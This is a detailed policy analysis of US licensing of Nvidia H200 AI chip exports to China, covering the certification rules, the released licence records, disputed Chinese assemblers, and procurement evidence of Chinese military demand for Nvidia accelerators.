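South Korean police said in 2024 that a Chengdu company led by a former Samsung and Hynix executive had made trial wafers in 15 months, when this usually takes four or five years. Trial wafers can be nearly all defective, so the total time saved in reaching mass production might have been much smaller.

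Both accounts come from investigators, who have reasons to make a theft look valuable, and charges do not establish guilt. However, in February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in an earlier CXMT case. CXMT also had other sources of know-how, including documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, so Samsung's former staff do not account for all its progress.

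### Which routes a chip sale opens

All five of these cases involved more than samples, but an older case relied more or less on samples alone. Three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Soviet engineers took one apart and flew their own version in 1947. This supports Farley's point that simpler technology spreads more easily, since a machinist could measure and remake the parts of a 1940s bomber.

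| Route | Case | Time | Result | Does selling an accelerator provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples alone | B-29 bomber | 3 years to first flight | A working copy | Yes |
| Samples and documents | IBM computers | 7–8 years behind the originals | Compatible but often unreliable machines | Samples and public manuals |
| Licensed design | AMD processors | 2 years | A nearly identical chip, made by an outside factory | No |
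| Technical help | Rocket reviews | Months | A corrected diagnosis | Possibly, through customer support |
| Hired people | ASML and Samsung staff | Several years | A light source; memory in mass production | No |

The times are not strictly comparable, since correcting one fault in a rocket is a much smaller job than building a computer industry. But the general pattern agrees with the view of a task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), which advises the Pentagon. The task force ranked turnkey factories, joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching among the most effective ways to transfer technology, and the sale of finished products near the bottom.

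The buyer of an H200 gets a finished product and can also read Nvidia's programming manuals. The Soviet evidence suggests that a Chinese designer would mostly learn about architecture from these, such as which instructions to support and how to organise the memory. That is useful, perhaps very useful to a company trying to run Nvidia's software. A factory would learn much less, judging by CXMT and the Shenzhen team, which needed people who had done the work before.

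Large sales can also bring some technical help. Suppliers' engineers help big customers install systems and find out why they are slow, which mostly teaches the customers how to run accelerators. Failure analysis is more sensitive. If hundreds of modules failed early and the buyer asked why, a full answer might explain a weakness in the joints between the die and its memory, which could help a Chinese company that packages its own accelerators. BIS could limit what a supplier's engineers may explain without blocking the sale.

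Refusing to sell H200s would not stop a Chinese company from hiring a Samsung engineer or licensing a design from someone else. But those routes make sample chips more valuable, because a person who has worked on TSMC's process would notice things in a cross-section that a newcomer would miss. The Shenzhen team seems to have combined expertise and hardware in a similar way, using former ASML staff and second-hand parts. Laboratories that already employ such people are therefore the most worrying.

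### Missing cases

Nobody has a complete list of copying attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. A state that secretly copied a military chip would have good reason to hide it. Failures are also hard to find, because a laboratory that learns nothing useful from a foreign chip, and the officials who funded the work, have no reason to announce it.

Hiring and licensing are easier to detect than reverse engineering. Hiring leaves contracts and travel records and angers the former employer, and licences are usually public. A laboratory that takes apart a lawfully bought chip may leave almost no trace outside its own files. Public cases therefore probably understate somewhat how useful samples are compared with hiring and licences.

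Intelligence agencies can miss even widespread military use. By 1985 the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and had reliable reports that the Soviet military was interested in them or developing uses for them. But it could not name any Soviet weapon or other military system that contained one, although its analysts thought they would eventually find firm evidence.

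## Licence rules and the record of approved buyers

An exporter that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance who will use them and how the buyer will keep military users out. BIS set the terms in nine certifications, which took effect on 15 January 2026. It reviews an application case by case if the exporter supplies the certifications or commits to supply them before shipping. Any other application faces a presumption of denial.

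Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipping the same chips directly from Taiwan, reselling them inside China, or sending them to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. Dhar explains in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that H200s assembled in Taiwan also have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and that the US government collects its 25 per cent there as a tariff.

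### The nine certifications

| Purpose | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Whose word it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and volume (three certifications) | US sales and chip specifications; no delay to US orders; exports of at most half of US sales | The exporter's |
| Military end use (one) | No military, intelligence or weapons users, including remote ones | The exporter's, relying on the buyer |
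| Customer screening and remote access (two) | The buyer's screening procedures; a list of certain remote users | The buyer's |
| Model weights (one) | Limits on who receives models trained on the chips | The buyer's |
| Site security (one) | A description of the buyer's physical security | The buyer's, passed on by the exporter |
| Laboratory testing (one) | A test of every shipment before export | An independent US laboratory's |

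The supply certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US users. For each product, the total computing power it exports to China and Macau must also not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Nvidia can use its own sales records to show that it meets these requirements, and BIS can check this within the United States.

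The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no such user, and no company on the Entity List, will get remote access. Nvidia can check a buyer's name against a list, but it must also predict who will log in to another company's data centre over several years. If the buyer later rents time to a weapons institute, Nvidia may still have been honest when it made the statement. Nvidia also has few people to investigate such cases. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

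The buyer provides most of the information about remote access. It describes how it screens customers, and the exporter forwards the description to BIS. The buyer also lists intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The list helps identify an institute that signs up under its own name, but if the institute rents through a reseller, the list may contain only the reseller.

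The binding text of the rule only requires the exporter to submit a description of the screening, although BIS called the screening "rigorous" when it introduced the rule. Officials can refuse a licence if the description is poor, but the rule sets no minimum standard, so an outsider cannot tell what officials accept.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on other hardware. The buyer must also keep military users from accessing the trained models over a network.

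The promise about weights seems to cover only buyers that provide computing as a service. A carmaker that trains models on its own H200s and rents none of them out would not have to make it. The promise is also hard to reconcile with how Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba work, since Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. On a plain reading, publishing weights trained on licensed chips would break the promise, but the rule does not mention open publication.

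The site security certification also describes how the buyer physically protects the chips. Guards and locks make theft by outsiders harder, but they don't stop an owner from removing a chip.

Only the laboratory test comes from someone with no stake in the sale. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and earn nothing from the export except its fee. It may test a representative sample of each batch. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not exceed the figures in the application. This would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip under an H200 label. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described the test as covering "performance and security", but the binding text specifies only performance. The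 laboratory finishes its work before the chip leaves the country, so the test can't show what the buyer does with it later.

BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Confirming what happens inside a Chinese data centre would require inspections after delivery.

### Opening a licensed chip

None of the nine certifications forbids buyers from opening or analysing a chip, so BIS would have to rely on the ban on military use or on the standard condition against changing the end use. The ban on military use would not clearly cover a commercial chip designer that took an H200 apart to improve its own product, even if it later sold that product to the armed forces.

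BIS could address reverse engineering directly by adding conditions to an individual licence, such as requiring the buyer to account for every module by serial number and return those that fail. It is unclear whether any licence contains such a condition, because BIS mostly keeps conditions confidential. Nvidia has said only that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

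### The released licence files

Members of Congress had sought the licence records since the policy began. In December 2025 Senator Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Commerce Department to disclose each approval within 48 hours, according to *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* in Virginia Business. By July the department had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

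On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

The files cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Exporters asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The Russian-language article *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports 54 applications, of which BIS approved 21, denied one, returned nine without action and was still reviewing 23.

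BIS approved 21 of the 22 applications it decided, but only a quarter of the chips requested, because it left the largest requests undecided or sent them back. Nvidia applied to sell 610,000 chips to Alibaba and 508,000 to a ByteDance unit in Malaysia, and BIS approved neither application. BIS returned all five applications for Chinese companies' data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which together covered more than 1.1 million chips. This was to be expected, since those sites never qualified for case-by-case review under the rule.

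The table combines the article's figures with those for Didi, a ride-hailing company, from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17% |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Didi | 99,780 | 11% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | 1% |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | 0.5% |
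| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Others | 345,028 | 39% |

The committee drew attention to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Their combined share is:

(150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000) ÷ 879,868 = 272,000 ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that only Tencent was formally on it when BIS approved the sales.

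BIS seems to have limited each licence to 75,000 chips. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* described this as a limit for each buyer, and The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* as a limit for each licence. The files fit the second description better. Tencent and ByteDance each got approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about as many from AMD, so a buyer could double its allowance by using both suppliers.

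Business Today reported that Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they had asked for, while Alibaba received 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Officials may have trusted Alibaba less, but they may equally have applied the same limit to a company that had asked for far more.

The files contain less about how BIS judged risk. Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to the committee's release, so officials could not use those assessments to tell one buyer from another. The files do not show what the reviewing agencies wrote in response. They stop on 11 May, and Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report in July that the telecoms company ZTE also had clearance.

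### From approval to delivery

No approved chip had shipped by 11 May. According to The Decoder, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect China's own chip industry. The first H200s reached Chinese companies over the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. The Next Web reported that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, while Business Today treats it as revenue from the H200 alone.

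Even if all of it came from H200s, it would account for only a small part of the approvals. Nvidia did not give a number of chips, but at an assumed price of $30,000 each:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

That is about 9 per cent of the 879,868. Sales in the previous quarter were even smaller, at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. AMD's deliveries are unknown.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the same assumed price, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the figure is wrong. The difference matters because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and chips stored there have already left American control, whether or not Beijing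 lets them into the mainland.

The record of approved buyers is very short. Most had received few chips or none by November, and those with chips had owned them for only a few months. If nobody has caught an approved buyer diverting an H200, that is weak evidence that the licence conditions work, because there have been few chips to divert and not much time to detect it.

### Maginfra and New Matrix

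The sharpest dispute over the files concerns two little-known Chinese firms, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies. BIS approved them to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. Mast called them "fake companies".

*Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) recounts how New York Times reporters went to look for these firms. Maginfra's listed address was a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks, and the building's receptionists had never heard of the company. When BIS approved New Matrix, the firm's address was a compound that thousands of companies use as their address on paper. New Matrix later moved its registration to an office in a Beijing industrial park. The reporters found that office unfinished, with wires hanging from the ceiling.

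The two companies were supposed to build servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which requires a factory or at least a workshop, and the reporters found no sign of either. An empty registered office alone doesn't prove that a company is fake, since firms often work at a different address. BIS also cleared Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, and both can clearly assemble servers.

Ownership is probably the more serious concern. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, and analysts told the newspaper they believed Maginfra was an Inspur offshoot. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS listed in 2024. If these companies are as closely linked as they appear, a listed company could handle chips it cannot buy under its own name.

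The suspended rule on affiliates might not have stopped this, because it depends on ownership percentages and the reported evidence shows only shared people, patents and investors. A reviewer would have had to investigate who was behind each firm, which takes longer than checking a name against a list.

The Commerce Department replied that several agencies deliberate over each licence. Nvidia said that all its shipments were legal and authorised, and that it no longer ships H200s to China. Neither explained what the reviewers knew about the two firms. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

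Assemblers matter especially for reverse engineering because they handle loose modules, before these are installed in racks and connected to a network, and some modules normally fail during assembly. An assembler that reported ten more failures than occurred would have enough samples for a laboratory. The certifications on site security and customer screening describe the final recipient, so they would not necessarily cover the assembler's site.

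### The case for licensed sales

The best argument for selling H200s to China is that the sales would weaken Huawei. A Chinese company that buys an H200 has less need for a Huawei accelerator. Huawei then has less money for research, and the factories that make its chips get less practice at finding defects. Chinese programmers also keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so switching away from it later is harder.

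When President Trump announced the policy, he said it would cut demand for Chinese chips and keep American firms ahead. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that shutting American companies out could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

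Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, called the idea of discouraging Chinese competitors a "fantasy". Beijing would never let its companies stay dependent on Nvidia, according to testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank.

Beijing's behaviour since then partly supports both sides. Chinese officials restricted H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers, so they evidently agree that the sales would hurt those companies. But they could prevent that harm by refusing the chips, and they mostly did. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged in August that the chips had arrived too late because Chinese-made ones were already taking over the market. Chinese companies might have become dependent on American chips, as the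 argument for sales predicted, if their government had let them choose freely.

The sales also bring in money for the government, about $600 million if a 25 per cent tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of chips at their sale price. Two Democratic representatives, Gabe Amo and Gregory Meeks, objected that the payment was probably illegal, because the export control law forbids charging fees for licences. A statement from Rep. Amo's office added that the payment gives the government a reason to approve more chips than is safe. The licensed sales to China matter less to Nvidia's revenue than its lobbying might suggest, since they were about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue it reported in the same quarter.

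Another argument for licensing is practical and does not depend on Beijing's cooperation. A licensed H200 gives BIS a named user, a list of remote customers and a promise about model weights to check, none of which comes with a smuggled one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the policy trades strict exclusion for "managed access" and immediately raised questions about enforceability. The argument depends on how good the checks are. It also assumes that licensed chips replace smuggled ones, but a Chinese company short of computing power might well want both.

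### The case against licensed sales

The main argument against the policy is that a military user needs only a tiny share of the chips BIS approved. One in a thousand would be about 880 chips, enough computing power to exceed the threshold at which BIS now requires a licence for remote access. Companies such as Tencent and Alibaba sell computing to a very large number of customers, and the assurance that none is a military user comes mainly from the companies themselves.

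Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Fox News reported that Meeks objected on legal grounds. He argued that Congress had declared it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, and that the Justice Department had recently described chips like the H200 in court as "integral to modern military applications".

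Supporters reply that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, that BIS limits the volume, and that the licences forbid military use. The chip's age matters in the commercial race between American and Chinese AI companies, but it matters much less to a weapons institute, which only needs a chip good enough for its own work. The volume limits don't help much either, because diverting even one chip in a thousand would be worrying. The remaining safeguard, the ban on military use, is useful only if BIS can find out when a buyer breaks it.

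In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by Mast that would let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, as it can block an arms sale. The bill would also ban sales of the most powerful chips to countries of concern. Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast replied that the president's advisers were free to recommend selling H200s, but that he would recommend against it.

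## Evidence linking buyers to armed forces and weapons makers

An approved buyer is more likely to pass chips or computing power to a weapons maker if it already works with one. Critics of the licences assume that most large Chinese companies do, because of military–civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The policy is meant to let the armed forces use the technology and skills of commercial companies and universities, and to let companies profit from defence research. O'Keeffe writes in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* (2026) that Beijing requires private companies to collaborate with the armed forces. She adds that the Pentagon could in theory use this requirement to label almost any Chinese company with a US presence as military.

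A policy that covers companies as different as missile makers and taxi apps is weak evidence about any one of them. Judging a particular buyer requires evidence of what it has sold, to whom, and whether the goods were delivered.

### From a civilian firm to a military user

Contracts provide the most direct link. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, reports that the National University of Defense Technology awarded a contract worth about $55 million to Digital China, a Shenzhen-listed distributor, for a cluster of 474 computing nodes. The university belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and has been on the Entity List since 2015. Other contracts are harder to spot. The Wire China found that a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing had included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for building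 work.

Many universities do civilian and defence research on the same campus. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s, a version of Nvidia's older A100 made for China, and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. The university has also supplied a ship design institute that belongs to China's state shipbuilder, a defence manufacturer, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade.

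Military users can also rent access to AI chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force gave Paratera, a commercial seller of computing power, a 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) contract for time on AI chips in a civilian data centre.

Dealers often serve both kinds of customer. WireScreen counted 374 suppliers, from large public companies to one-person firms, and found that some had switched from trading food to selling AI chips in a day. Military units also asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which made the purchases look domestic.

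Finally, companies can share staff. Changkuai, a server maker that Nvidia names as a partner, has applied for ten patents, all listing the same three inventors. The Wire China reported that the same three names appear on patents from Sugon and from Nettrix, which former Sugon executives founded. Sugon and Nettrix are both on the Entity List. Three matching names are very probably not a coincidence, though a single match easily could be.

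### What a procurement record proves

Chinese public bodies, including some military ones, publish notices of many of their purchases. These notices provide most of the public evidence about military use of Nvidia chips.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A body wanted the hardware | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Award | A named supplier agreed to provide it at a stated price | Whether it arrived, and where it came from |
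| Delivery record | The buyer received it | Who used it, and for what |
| Research paper naming the chip | Somebody used it for the work described | Who owned it, and how they got it |

A contract award is fairly good evidence that the supplier could find the chips, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check this before announcing a winner, but it is not conclusive. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing military supercomputers, had to revise and readvertise some requests after the first attempts failed, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

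### The WireScreen records

For WireScreen's study, the largest, John Costello examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them named an accelerator by model. The A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The New York Times counted more than 500 cases in which military units sought Nvidia chips, by name or by a matching specification. Nearly every branch of the armed forces appeared, including units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games.

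Not all 500 records show a violation of export law. Some of the requests came before the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, and the 70 records for the A800 date from the year or so when Nvidia could generally sell it in China. Some tenders failed, and a unit that advertised twice may appear twice, so 500 is not the number of purchases either. The count also misses any purchase that the armed forces kept secret.

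The records do not cover delivery, so Costello went too far in saying they showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Still, it would be very surprising if none of these suppliers had delivered anything in six years. One of them, Sitonholy, was an Nvidia partner when it won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a military cyber unit in Guangdong. Nobody has shown that it delivered them, but in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods for the PLA. Nvidia says it has not done business with Sitonholy for several years.

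According to Costello, the military took about a year to adapt to the controls by lowering some of its technical requirements and buying through new kinds of companies. The restrictions therefore seem to have delayed chip purchases and made them more expensive without cutting off the supply.

### Nvidia's partners

The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 from organisations on the Entity List or with military ties. The customers included a PLA unit and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities known for military research. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000.

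The study shows that Nvidia's partners do business with military customers, but not that the partners sold those customers restricted chips. Some of the tenders were for Nvidia products, while others may have been for equipment with no Nvidia parts. Nvidia replied that companies are free to join its partner network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us".

That reply has some merit, but about a fifth of the partners had such customers. If Nvidia relies on a similar network to learn who will use a licensed H200, it will often be asking companies that have a reason to withhold the answer.

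### Universities with H200s

C4ADS studied contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for other products. One of the four examples C4ADS published, a request from Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender, so some of the 56 chips may not have been bought.

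The best evidence about the H200 comes from Reuters' November 2026 report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, which drew on 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October, it bought two H200s for its management school from a little-known local company for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). That is about $61,500 per chip, roughly twice the expected price of a licensed H200. Scarcity could explain the difference, though the price may also have included other hardware.

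The university rented more than it bought. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, which carries the Reuters report at greater length, describes two contracts that the cybersecurity school awarded in January for seven months' access to eight-chip H200 servers. Each cost about 441,000 yuan. If each covered one server running continuously, the price was:

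441,000 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,100 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan per chip-hour

Another Chinese university was offered H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour, so an estimate of one server per contract seems about right. The school wanted the servers for fine-tuning, which trains an existing AI model further for a particular job, and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan to simulate structures and fluid flow on at least 24 A100s.

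These records are better evidence of smuggling or older stock than of diversion by approved buyers. No licensed H200 had shipped by 11 May, but the university awarded the H200 rental contracts in January, and WireScreen's records all end in 2025. Only the two chips bought in October could have come from a licensed shipment, but Reuters had reported a week earlier that small numbers of H200s were reaching China by indirect routes.

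An earlier Reuters review, described in NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025), found that the PLA Air Force Medical University issued a tender in August 2025 for eight H200s to train a language model for medical research and biosurveillance. The review also found that researchers at civilian universities had used four H200s to train a detector of AI-generated images and named the chips in their paper. Naming the chips in a paper is stronger proof of possession or access than a tender, but military researchers have good reason to leave such details out.

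### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies on 7 January 2025. It added three other approved buyers, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, on 8 June 2026, four weeks after the released licence records end.

But the Pentagon had reached its view much earlier. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in a letter of 7 October 2025 that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list. The department posted a list that included them in February, then withdrew it within minutes. O'Keeffe reports that White House officials objected because the list dropped two Chinese memory makers, not because it added Alibaba. The Pentagon had therefore already concluded that these companies aided the Chinese military when BIS approved their licences.

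How much that conclusion is worth depends on the legal test, which Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) sets out. A company qualifies if it does business in the United States, directly or indirectly, and meets either of two conditions:

- it has sufficient connections to the PLA or another body under China's Central Military Commission;
- it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry, which can mean being affiliated with the PLA, the defence science agency or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

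A company can meet the second condition without having sold anything to the armed forces. The Pentagon cited Alibaba's affiliation with the ministry, which regulates most of China's technology industry, and a tie to the agency that oversees state-owned companies. Alibaba denies any relationship with that agency. In its lawsuit, described in AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), it argues that "a regulator is not an affiliate" and that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry. It also says it holds no military certification or licence.

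Courts have found fault with several of the Pentagon's listings. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). An appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, a maker of laser sensors (Morgan Lewis, 2026). In Alibaba's case, a judge has so far only stopped the government from penalising contractors that share Alibaba's lobbyists. Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that the company remains on the list and that the judge wants to see the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the designation.

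The Pentagon's list does not ban exports either. BIS has treated an earlier version as a red flag, a reason for an exporter to investigate further. Under BIS's own rules, a company counts as a military end user only if its actions are intended to support military uses, which is closer to what a licensing officer needs to know. A company's absence from the Pentagon's list is weak evidence that it has no military ties, since the department removed ten companies in 2026 simply because they did not operate in the United States.

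### The allegations about Alibaba

A White House memo dated 1 November 2025 alleges that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military operations against American targets, the Financial Times reported. The memo also accuses the company of giving customer data, such as internet addresses and payment records, to the authorities and the PLA. According to Barchart, an investor site, the memo further alleges that Alibaba provided AI services to the PLA and that employees passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws.

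Alibaba has approval for 75,000 H200 chips. If it did provide AI services to the PLA, that would be a clear example of the remote access that the H200 licences forbid. But the newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "completely false", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. The press accounts do not identify a military unit, contract or particular operation. The memo reportedly draws on declassified top-secret intelligence, so officials may know much more than they have released.

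BIS licensed sales to Alibaba within about six months of the memo, but it is unclear why. The reviewers may have doubted the intelligence, trusted the licence conditions to prevent a repeat, or given more weight to the commercial arguments for selling.

### G42 and the Chinese missiles

The allegation most directly tied to a weapon involves G42, the main AI company of the United Arab Emirates. *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025) reports that US agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided technology that China used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. Sevastopulo's sources identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. Two people said the technology went to Huawei, and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. Such software could plausibly add range because missiles of this kind burn their fuel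 early and then coast, and a more efficient path can take them further without a new motor.

G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory", and Huawei said they were "entirely untrue". Some US officials were cautious about the intelligence, and officials disagreed about whether G42 knew of any military purpose. Sevastopulo found no evidence that the transfer would have broken a law. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later said G42 had passed on "U.S. technology", but Sevastopulo wrote that its exact nature was unclear.

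If the intelligence is right, know-how about flight software moved from a civilian AI company through a telecoms supplier to a missile maker. Nothing in the reporting connects that know-how to an American accelerator, so the case is better evidence about G42's reliability as a buyer than about what can be learned from a chip.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided that G42 met security and reporting requirements, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In July 2026 the department lifted all its restrictions on chip exports to the Emirates. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that this also removed the limits on Chinese remote access that the department had imposed through licences. The November rule on remote access has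 since brought the largest remote users back under licensing.

### What one eight-chip server can do

Nvidia does not dispute that military bodies have asked for its chips, but says the numbers are trivial. A spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and another statement dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (the type of processor that Nvidia sells as an AI accelerator). Many of the requests were indeed for a single server with eight chips.

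Such a server is far too small to train a leading language model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. One server with eight H800s would need:

2,800,000 ÷ 8 = 350,000 hours ≈ 40 years

An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed. A model that took 100,000 chips 90 days to train would take the server about 3,000 years.

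A military laboratory doesn't have to train its own model, because Chinese companies publish theirs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can run the whole model, although only for a limited number of people at once.

The laboratory could also adapt a published model to its own data. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the limit is about 70 billion parameters, and somewhat lower in practice. Methods that train only a small addition to the model need less memory and work on larger models. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* relays analysts' warnings that access on this scale can help a laboratory adapt published models for military research, cyber operations or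 autonomous weapons.

Some military AI models are small. Osborn's *China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles With AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid"* describes a method that researchers at another of the Seven Sons published in 2022 for training a neural network to steer a hypersonic glide vehicle past interceptors. A network that has to fit inside a missile and react in flight can't be very large, and training it would probably take far fewer than 100,000 chips.

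The comparison with huge networks is even less relevant to simulation. Engineers usually simulate airflow or explosions with 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia rates the H200 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second without its matrix units:

8 × 34 = 272 trillion operations a second

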